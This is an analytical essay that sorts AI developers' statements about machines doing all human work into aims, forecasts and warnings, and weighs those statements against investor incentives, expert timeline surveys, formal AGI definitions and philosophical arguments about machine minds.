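# The claim that AI will do everything humans can do: forecast or valuation narrative?

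## What AI developers have said about machines doing all human work

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) say they are building machines that will do all, or nearly all, of the work people do. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. They usually call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all kinds of mental work, though the term has no agreed definition. Some developers prefer "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond any human being.

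Workers, voters, governments and investors all want to know whether AI will do everything humans can do. Investors' answer sets the price of companies, some of which have little or no revenue. The same statement can therefore be both a forecast, which events may prove wrong, and part of a valuation narrative, an account of the future that serves to justify a company's price. Telling the two apart starts with the exact words, because the popular summary, that AI companies expect AI to take everyone's job, combines very different statements.

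### Aims, forecasts, promises and warnings

A developer who states an aim reports an intention, and later failing or giving up would not show that the statement was false when made. In the plainest example, the researchers Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a start-up called Mechanize in April 2025. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems practise using a computer, finishing long tasks that have no clear test of success, coordinating with others, and changing priorities after an interruption. The founders wrote that they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They gave no date, though elsewhere they have put full automation ten to thirty years off, and they acknowledged that the AI models of the time were unreliable and could not carry out long plans. Fortune reported that social media users ridiculed Besiroglu for the venture,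 but ridicule has no bearing on whether full automation will happen.

A forecast states that a described event will happen by some date, with a stated or implied probability, and what happens by then shows whether it was right. At a forum of the "All-In" podcast in September 2025, Musk said that AI smarter than any single human at anything might arrive "as soon as next year". Axios' *Shield your eyes* put this remark first in its guide to the industry's utopian predictions. A prediction with no date ("the day will come") is not a forecast in this sense, because it has no deadline after which it can be shown wrong.

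In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful and well-intentioned rival that came close to AGI first. It suggested that a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years could trigger this commitment. Keeping the promise is within OpenAI's power, so one can judge it by the company's conduct without holding any view on when AGI will arrive.

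Warnings are hard to judge as forecasts. Someone who warns describes a bad outcome so that others will act to prevent it or prepare for it. A warning usually includes a forecast, but if people listen and the harm never comes, the forecast looks wrong even though the warning worked. Warnings also often use the word "could", which is compatible with any outcome. Much of what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said about jobs is a warning.

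### Anthropic: from half of entry-level jobs to a "decent possibility"

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's warning, in a May 2025 interview, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This is a large claim, but it leaves out senior office staff and manual workers. Amodei said he was speaking up because AI companies and the government were "sugar-coating" what was coming. He anticipated the objection that he was "just hyping it up" and asked sceptics to consider what would follow if the warning were right. Axios noted the irony that he had spent that same day on stage promoting what his products could do.

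In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay published that January, he used a weaker verb and a much wider scope than before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as predicting that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, which need not mean that those jobs would be lost. Yet he also thought that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. If AI kept improving exponentially, which he called likely based on its record but "not certain", it would be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He therefore expects AI's capabilities to advance faster than its effects on employment.

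In May 2026 Amodei spoke at a press briefing on financial services in Manhattan, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. According to Fortune (2026), he this time cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper to use. By this reasoning, if AI automates 90% of a job, demand for the work might grow enough to keep people busy on the remaining 10%.

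A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts. The sentence gives no percentage or date. He called lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous, and said he had warned of it to give policymakers and companies time to adapt. A footnote adds that the speed of AI may overwhelm the usual ways in which labour markets recover, including the Jevons paradox. This is compatible with what the bankers heard about that mechanism, since it can operate and still be too weak, but the footnote
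addresses its limits.

Anthropic is more guarded in its own documents than its chief executive is. In an economic policy framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) said that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" and that the company was "not seeking job displacement". It also said it could not confidently forecast AI capabilities even a few years ahead, while Amodei's essay called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" likely if existing trends held for another year or two. The framework groups its policy proposals by the severity of the scenario, beginning with unemployment of about 5% and then about 10%. Planning for several such scenarios does not require expecting any particular one. Headlines tend to obscure this, and readers can easily miss the "could" in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), which covered a later set of three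 Anthropic scenarios.

In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treated this as a refutation of the CEO's 2025 warning. It is evidence against a fast version of that warning, but it cannot settle the matter because the period the warning covers runs until 2030.

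### OpenAI: from "most economically valuable work" to "not the future we want"

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported at the time. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers most paid work, not all of it, and excludes work that nobody pays for. "Outperform" refers to what the systems can do and does not imply that employers will use them in place of staff. OpenAI gave no date and called the timeline uncertain.

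OpenAI's emphasis shifted in 2026. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that the goal was to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the new principles as less about AGI and more about who holds power.

On 26 May Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, by video, that he did not expect the "jobs apocalypse" some other AI companies talk about. In the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He changed his mind partly because he had tried having an AI answer his messages. He found that people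 care about dealing with a person, and went back to writing some of the replies himself. He also said the risk might still materialise. These remarks concern employment, so someone could agree with all of them and still believe that machines will be able to do every task.

Two weeks later, on 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the statement that seems to contradict the rest most directly. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They said such a future would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. But they were stating a preference about how the world uses AI, and they made no claim about what AI will be unable to do. Because they wrote "entirely", even an economy that machines run almost completely would be consistent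 with their statement.

The same document sets out three goals, and two of them suggest the opposite: to build an automated AI researcher and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The third is to speed up economic growth. Altman and Pachocki do not redefine AGI, so if the Charter's definition still holds, everyone on Earth would own a system that does most paid work better than people do. Whatever they would prefer, it is hard to see how the labour market would then stay much the same. The plan's only dated forecast is that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have" AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff, though "may" is tentative and "significant fraction" is vague.

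### Sutskever, Musk, Meta and Microsoft

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, received an honorary degree from the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025. He told the new graduates that AI would one day do everything people can do: "Not just some of them, but all of them" (transcribed in Shimabukuro, 2025). His reason was that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital one should be able to do the same things. He gave a timescale of three, five, maybe ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. He was speaking of capability, and he left open what people would then do all day.

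At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025, Elon Musk predicted that work would become optional within ten to twenty years. In September 2026 he said that humanoid robots would bring an "age of abundance", as Fore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*. After a White House event on AI at the end of that month, however, he said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, also reported him arguing that AI will boost the demand for human labour. Optional work and rising demand for workers could both come true at different times, but they are hard to reconcile as a description of one future.

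Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talks less about replacing people. In a short manifesto in July 2025, he looked forward to a "personal superintelligence" that helps each person reach their own goals. He was more specific that January, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its rivals would "probably in 2025" have an AI able to work as a mid-level software engineer.

*Stop calling it inevitable*, a commentary hostile to the industry's leaders, reports that Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman expects AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A Fortune headline in the sidebar of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, gives 18 months for "all white-collar work". The headline drops the exception that "most" allows for tasks that turn out to be difficult.

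| When | Speaker and audience | Wording | Kind | Date for the event | How much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI, to the public | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Aim (with promises in the same document) | None | Most paid work | OpenAI |
| 17 April 2025 | Mechanize's founders, at its launch | "the full automation of the economy" | Aim | None | All | Barnett and colleagues |
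| 28 May 2025 | Amodei, to reporters, with government in mind | "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" (reporters' paraphrase) | Warning, forecast | One to five years | Half of one group | Axios |
| 6 June 2025 | Sutskever, to graduates | "Not just some of them, but all of them" | Forecast | Three, five, maybe ten years | All | Shimabukuro |
| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg, to the public | "everyone having a personal superintelligence" | Aim, undated prediction | None | Not stated | Axios |
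| September 2025 | Musk, to a podcast forum | "smarter than any single human at anything" | Forecast | 2026 ("might") | All | Axios |
| January 2026 | Amodei, to the public | "better than humans at essentially everything" | Warning, forecast with a condition | A few years | Nearly all | Axios |
| Early 2026 | Suleyman, to the press | Most white-collar work fully automated (paraphrase) | Forecast | 12 to 18 months | Most office work | *Stop calling it inevitable* |
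| 26 May 2026 | Altman, to a bank's conference | No "jobs apocalypse" | Undated prediction | None | Not stated | Claims Journal |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, to the public | "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" | Aim; forecast about research | March 2028, for research only | Less than all | Altman and Pachocki |
| June 2026 | Amodei, to policymakers | "significant enduring job loss" | Warning | None | Not stated | Amodei |
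| September 2026 | Musk, after a White House event | "age of abundance" | Undated prediction | None | Not stated | Kanchwala |

Suleyman's prediction is the most open to being proved wrong, because it has a near date and, as reported, no hedge. Musk's date was just as near, but he said "might". Whether the dated predictions have come true depends on what counts as fulfilling them, which few speakers specified.

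### Who pays, and who is listening

AI developers have to spend a great deal on buying or renting specialised chips and data centres, months or years before the revenue arrives. Meta and Google can pay for much of this out of their advertising profits. Younger companies have to sell shares to outside investors, who are paying now for profits they expect much later. In his April 2026 principles, Altman conceded that it looks weird to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and explained the spending by his belief in a future of universal prosperity.

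Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is an extreme case. He founded it after leaving OpenAI, to develop what the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development* describes as safe AI systems with superhuman capabilities. The Decoder noted that investors valued it at more than $30 billion at the time of his speech, though it had no product or revenue. Such a valuation can rest only on beliefs about the future and the people involved. Mechanize's founders made the financial case in their launch announcement, which ends with the names of the start-up's investors. They wrote that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, and called this market "absurdly large".

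Reuters reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for an initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* noted that OpenAI filed its paperwork on the same day it published the June plan, and suggested that the plan read partly as public relations.

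However, investors are never the only audience for what AI developers say. A bank deciding whether to buy AI tools also hears what a developer's chief executive says about the bank's employees. Engineers hear these statements when they choose an employer, and many hold shares in the company they work for. Governments hear them too, and can regulate a developer or become its customer. In his June essay, Amodei asks the American government to take the power to block dangerous models. When a developer tells investors that its product will replace office workers, those workers also hear it.

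Axios ended its guide by remarking that an industry in need of hundreds of billions of dollars "may have no choice but to promise paradise". That is a guess about motive, and some of the record doesn't fit it well. Amodei has predicted mass unemployment as well as cures for cancer, and in the 2025 interview he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he said was plainly against his economic interest. But investors can also take a warning that a product could replace half of all junior office staff as a sign that the product is very powerful.

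## What "everything humans can do" can mean

Sutskever was talking about ability when he told graduates that AI would do all the things people can do. Mechanize's founders, who want "the full automation of the economy", were talking about machines actually doing the work, and Musk's prediction that work will be optional is about how people will live. The phrase "everything humans can do" is loose enough to cover all three, and it can express at least five separate claims, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

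| Short name | The claim |
|---|---|
| Mental reading | AI can do every mental task that people can do |
| Physical reading | AI can do every task, including those that need a body |
| Cost reading | AI can do every task at lower cost than a person |
| Use reading | People and firms actually use AI for every task |
| No-paid-work reading | Nobody pays anyone to work |

### From ability to the end of paid work

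A person can accept any of these claims and consistently deny the one below it. For example, an AI system might know every electrical code and plan every circuit in a new house while no robot could yet feed the cable through the walls. The mental reading would then be true and the physical reading false. Such an AI may soon design the robot, but that is a further prediction about engineering and factories, and it needs its own evidence.

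An ability can also cost too much to be worth using. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a definition of AGI that allows running costs of up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A system at that limit could do the work, but an employer trying to control costs would keep its human staff.

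People also do not always use what is better and cheaper. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, lists regulation as one of the barriers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference keynote published in AI as Normal Technology. If software could check prescriptions more accurately than a pharmacist for a few cents each, a pharmacy would still have to pay a pharmacist where the law requires a pharmacist's signature. Habit and organisation matter too. Narayanan recalls that factory owners gained little when they only swapped their steam engines for electric generators, and that manufacturers took 40 years to rearrange factories around electric power.

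Chess shows how the use reading can hold while the no-paid-work reading fails. Computers have outplayed the best humans since IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and anyone can now run a stronger player on a phone, but sponsors and spectators still pay grandmasters. Narayanan uses the example of radiologists, who have adopted AI eagerly while their numbers have grown. This is a weaker case because AI does only part of a radiologist's work.

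The order is only rough, because the stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A government could subsidise AI so heavily that firms used it even for work that people do more cheaply. Paid work could also end in a society where people still did a lot for one another without pay.

Many people connect AI's ability to do human work with unemployment. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. They may be right, but predicting unemployment from AI's ability also requires premises about cost, law and demand.

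The words "can" and "humans" are also ambiguous. Narayanan points out that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, or might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any of them. An employer could let it work unsupervised only in the first case. "Humans" could mean one person or the best person in each field. No single person can do everything humans can do, and an AI that matches one educated adult is far less capable than one that matches the best surgeon, the best translator and the best physicist.

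### Priests, judges, parents and chess champions

Some activities seem closed to AI however good it becomes. Holding the world chess title is the clearest example. Programs surpassed the best human players long ago, but the champion is still a person because the organisers admit only people to the contest. A program could win the title only if the organisers changed that rule, which they could do without any improvement in the software.

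Elected judges and priests get some of their powers from the office they hold. An AI system could draft a judgment or a sermon without anyone's permission, and its judgments might be better reasoned than the judge's. But the losing side could ignore them, because the power to bind the parties comes from the election and the law. Similarly, a Catholic priest's absolution depends on ordination. An AI system lacks this standing, which a legislature or a church can grant or refuse for reasons unrelated to competence.

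The obstacle to AI replacing live musicians is the audience's taste. Recordings have long reproduced the sound of a concert well enough for most listeners, but people still buy tickets, partly to be in the room while a person plays. If audiences came to enjoy robot performers just as much, this exception would disappear.

Some roles depend on a particular person, so neither a machine nor another human can fill them. A camera may capture a car crash better than a witness did, and an AI system may describe the footage more accurately than any bystander could, but the court also wants to hear what this witness saw and let lawyers question them. Similarly, nannies and teachers already do much of the feeding, teaching and comforting of children for pay, and robots might one day do it too, but doing this work does not give them a parent's relationship to the child. Parents also work unpaid, so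 definitions that mention only economically valuable work, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, leave out parenting.

Courts insist on human jurors, and chess organisers on human champions. If filling such roles counts as something AI "cannot do", the claim that AI will do everything is false and will stay false for as long as those rules last, whatever engineers build. This is a weak argument for scepticism, since machines could still do all other work. If filling them does not count, the claim shrinks to something much narrower than "everything", roughly that AI will be able to produce every result whose value does not depend on who produces it. Events could support or refute that claim, but it leaves open how much paid work depends on being done by a person.

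Setting the hard cases aside also invites abuse, because a developer whose system failed at teaching could claim that teaching had been essentially human all along. The exclusions therefore have to be fixed before the results come in, and their wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) told the researchers it surveyed to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. That wording excludes a judge's authority but still counts the drafting. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) told respondents to ignore whole tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans". Under that wording, a law reserving more tasks for people could make human-level AI easier to achieve.

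The hard cases can't be excluded under the no-paid-work reading, because a priest who draws a salary is a paid worker however one classifies the Mass. It seems fair to leave them out only when judging claims about ability.

### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

AI researchers give very different answers depending on the wording of the question. In October 2023, Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. The team asked in two ways when machines would overtake people at everything, and gave different questions to random subsets of respondents.

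One version, which 1,714 people answered, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, which 774 people answered, asked when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor". Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so both use the cost reading but exclude the hard cases.

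The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of the tasks milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the occupations milestone, the dates were 2037 and 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. If F_i(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, the combined forecast is the average of F_i(t) over all respondents, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 0.5. The headline dates, 2047 and 2116, are therefore not quite the median expert's dates, though people often describe them that way.

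The gap also appears in the raw survey answers, so it does not come from the curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among people asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

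This is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, or come very close. The gap between the two milestones has exceeded sixty years in every published wave of the survey, not only in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first wave, with 352 respondents, put full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the gap exists, and offered several possible explanations.

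The respondents may have had no settled view and formed one in response to the wording. There is good evidence that the form of a question affected their answers. On tasks alone, people asked to name a year put a 50% chance at 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it at 34.

The order of the questions may have contributed. Before the question on all occupations, respondents were asked when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking in detail about a job like surgery would have brought obstacles to automation to mind.

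Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A respondent who feared war or collapse would therefore give later dates for occupations. But the mean probability of automation within 20 years was about 35% for tasks and 12% for occupations. To explain that whole difference, respondents would need to put the chance of a disruption at roughly two in three, even if they assumed it would rule out automation altogether.

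When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. Healthcare, management, and the arts and media came next, and the building trades were not in the top five. These answers count against the idea that some respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and only mental work when they read "task".

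The remaining suggestion is that respondents ignored the instruction and answered when employers would *adopt* the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it states that the occupations estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question asked. If specialists can misread the question with time to study it, people filling in a questionnaire probably did too. In the journal version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues no longer mention adoption or physical work but keep the disruption clause and the order of questions. Misreading and question order together seem the most likely explanation, though the survey was not designed to separate their effects.

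Writers who quote a date from the survey have mostly chosen the earlier of the two. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cite the survey. Seven gave at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the one for tasks. He proposes pooling the answers, which, together with some changes to the statistics, yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single forecast is harder to quote selectively, but it hides a sharp disagreement. For the last decades of this century, the answers on occupations fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so hardly anyone in that group holds a view close to the average.

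The survey is also becoming dated. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to be able to wire a house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem, as Live Science reported that month. Grace's October 2025 post about the survey's methods, *FAQ*, mentioned a further wave in 2024, with results "coming soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey of experts.

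The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a different question in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median date was 2050. This target is in most respects easier than the AI Impacts one, since it leaves out physical work, tolerates some failures and allows a fivefold cost. Yet the date is three years later, even after more than two years of rapid progress. The panels differ, and waiting for a majority to agree adds some delay, but readers can learn very little from a date quoted without its question.

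### What the formal definitions would count as success

Researchers have tried to make loose claims about AGI measurable. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme, which has six levels, from no AI at Level 0 to Level 5, where a system outperforms every human. Level 4 requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which Deep Blue reached only in the "narrow" category.

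A scale of levels is more informative than a single threshold, and it addresses the question of which humans the machine has to match. Two people can both say "AGI" and mean systems several levels apart, because even the lowest level for general systems is called "Emerging AGI". The top level covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is close to the mental reading of "everything" but does not include every mental task. Google researchers have since moved towards a list of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

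Hendrycks and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where AGI means matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to build intelligence tests. It divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. An AI system takes tests adapted from those given to people and receives a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. The theory also includes smell, touch and bodily movement, but Hendrycks and colleagues use ten digital domains and leave out those physical abilities, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains.

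A full score would therefore support the mental reading, but only for the abilities of one educated adult. Such an adult would need years of training to perform surgery or interpret between Korean and Portuguese, and a system that scored 100% could be equally unqualified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't settle whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it. This matters to an employer who wants the system to work unsupervised.

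Researchers also disagree about how to combine the scores. With a simple average, a system that has nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory scores 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every ability, since a person with an extreme deficit in one usually cannot function well. It therefore recalculates the score with a range of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise a weak ability. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, the same system scores zero. All of these averages give 100% only when all ten scores are perfect, so the choice doesn't change what counts as reaching the goal, but it can greatly change how close a system appears to be.

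| Definition | What counts as success | Physical work | Cost limit | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not excluded | None | Physical, with "most" for "every" |
| "Levels of AGI", top level | Outperforming everyone at a wide range of tasks | Excluded | None | Mental |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten abilities | Excluded | None | Mental, for one adult |
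| Grace and colleagues, either wording | Beating workers at every task or occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beating top professionals at 90% of tasks in each occupation | Excluded | Five times human cost | Mental, with a price ceiling |

None of these definitions covers the use reading, so a developer could meet any of them and announce AGI in good faith before AI had replaced any workers.

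Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI based on profit. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Charter's wording was too vague for a contract that depended on identifying that point. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that in December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. Under that agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

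That threshold fits none of the five readings. A chatbot that did a modest share of human work could earn $100 billion if enough people paid for it, and a system that could do everything might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply. The figure was based on what OpenAI owed its backers, not on the range of human abilities. It protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay those early investors in full. The two companies could still have disagreed about whether the threshold had been met, because it required only the "ability to generate" the money, not that the money had already been earned.

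In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. If so, the two companies no longer need to agree on what AGI is to determine what they owe each other.

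## The argument that machines will eventually be able to do everything

Whichever definition of AGI one adopts, there is a well-known argument that machines will get there, and it does not depend on any company's products or test results. Sutskever's comparison of the brain to a biological computer is a very short version, and in Shimabukuro's transcript he calls it the "one sentence summary" of why AI will be able to do all that people do. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

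1. People do everything they do by means of a physical brain and body.
2. Whatever a physical system does, some machine could do.
3. People will find out how to build that machine.
4. Someone will pay for it, and will have permission to build and use it.

If all four are true, machines will eventually do everything people do. Sutskever's sentence covers only the first two, and only for the brain. If nothing prevents a digital computer from doing what a brain does, then a computer could do it. But he concluded that the day "will come", which also requires somebody to find the means, pay for them and get permission.

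### Brains, computers and Gödel's theorem

Few critics of AI deny that people are physical. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, call their position a version of strict materialism. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can deny that people are physical, but would then have to name the tasks that need a soul.

Whether a machine could do what a physical system does depends on what counts as a machine. If a brain that scientists assembled from living cells counts, the premise is hard to reject, since nature already makes brains out of ordinary matter. But AI developers sell software that runs on digital chips, so they need the stronger claim that a *computer* could do it. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum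 computer, because an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. If Deutsch was right and the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that his principle is an unproved conjecture about physics.

They are right about that, but the argument doesn't need perfect simulation. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to their earlier book, distinguishes between simulating a behaviour (producing the same results by any method) and emulating it (going through the same internal steps). A pocket calculator simulates a schoolchild's multiplication without emulating it. Machines need only simulate human behaviour to do all the work people do.

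The best-known attempt to prove that computers cannot match the mind comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules) that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence of arithmetic unprovable within that system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows the mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if he was right, no machine could have all human cognitive abilities.

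The physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in steps. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my reasoning powers. I know that I am sound, meaning I prove only truths, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that G(F′) is true. But by Gödel's theorem F′ can't prove G(F′), so I know something that the system supposed to capture my reasoning can't prove, and F therefore doesn't capture all my reasoning powers.

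The weak premise is "I know that I am sound". Some of the proofs mathematicians publish turn out to be wrong. F can also prove for itself that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true. The human adds only the conviction that F is consistent, and nobody has an infallible way of knowing this about a system as complicated as their own mind. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reviews the history of the argument and rejects both versions. He agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone do not rule out a mechanical mind.

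Even if Penrose were right that the brain uses physical processes no ordinary computer can simulate, that would not rule out a machine that uses the same processes.

AI's recent mathematical proofs cannot refute Penrose, but they are relevant to his argument. A computer could check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, so the proof lies inside a formal system, where Gödel's limit does not apply. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the proof had thrown the mathematical world into disarray. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve either problem. Nearly all the theorems that human mathematicians publish also have proofs inside standard formal systems, so a machine subject to Gödel's limit could still do a mathematician's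 job.

### Skill and understanding

Sutskever's version mentions only the brain, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that considering the brain alone leaves out too much. In his view, experienced drivers and nurses do not consult rules. Their skill comes from having a body and from long practice in particular situations, and no list of instructions could capture it.

Dreyfus began his critique in the 1960s, when engineers wrote the rules for AI programs by hand, and he was largely right about those programs. Today's systems learn from examples, so nobody has to put the skill into words. That answers much of his objection, but not the part about machines lacking a body. Landgrebe and Smith similarly argue that nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. But a robot with cameras and touch sensors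 could generate such data by practising, much as a child does. How much practice it would need and what that would cost are engineering questions that no general principle settles.

AI's mathematical results are little evidence that machines will be able to do physical work, because proofs don't require any. They do suggest that specialists predict poorly which abilities will come first, since the researchers in the 2023 survey had expected AI to be able to wire a house well before it could solve a problem like Navier–Stokes.

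John Searle raised a different kind of objection in 1980. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man inside does not.

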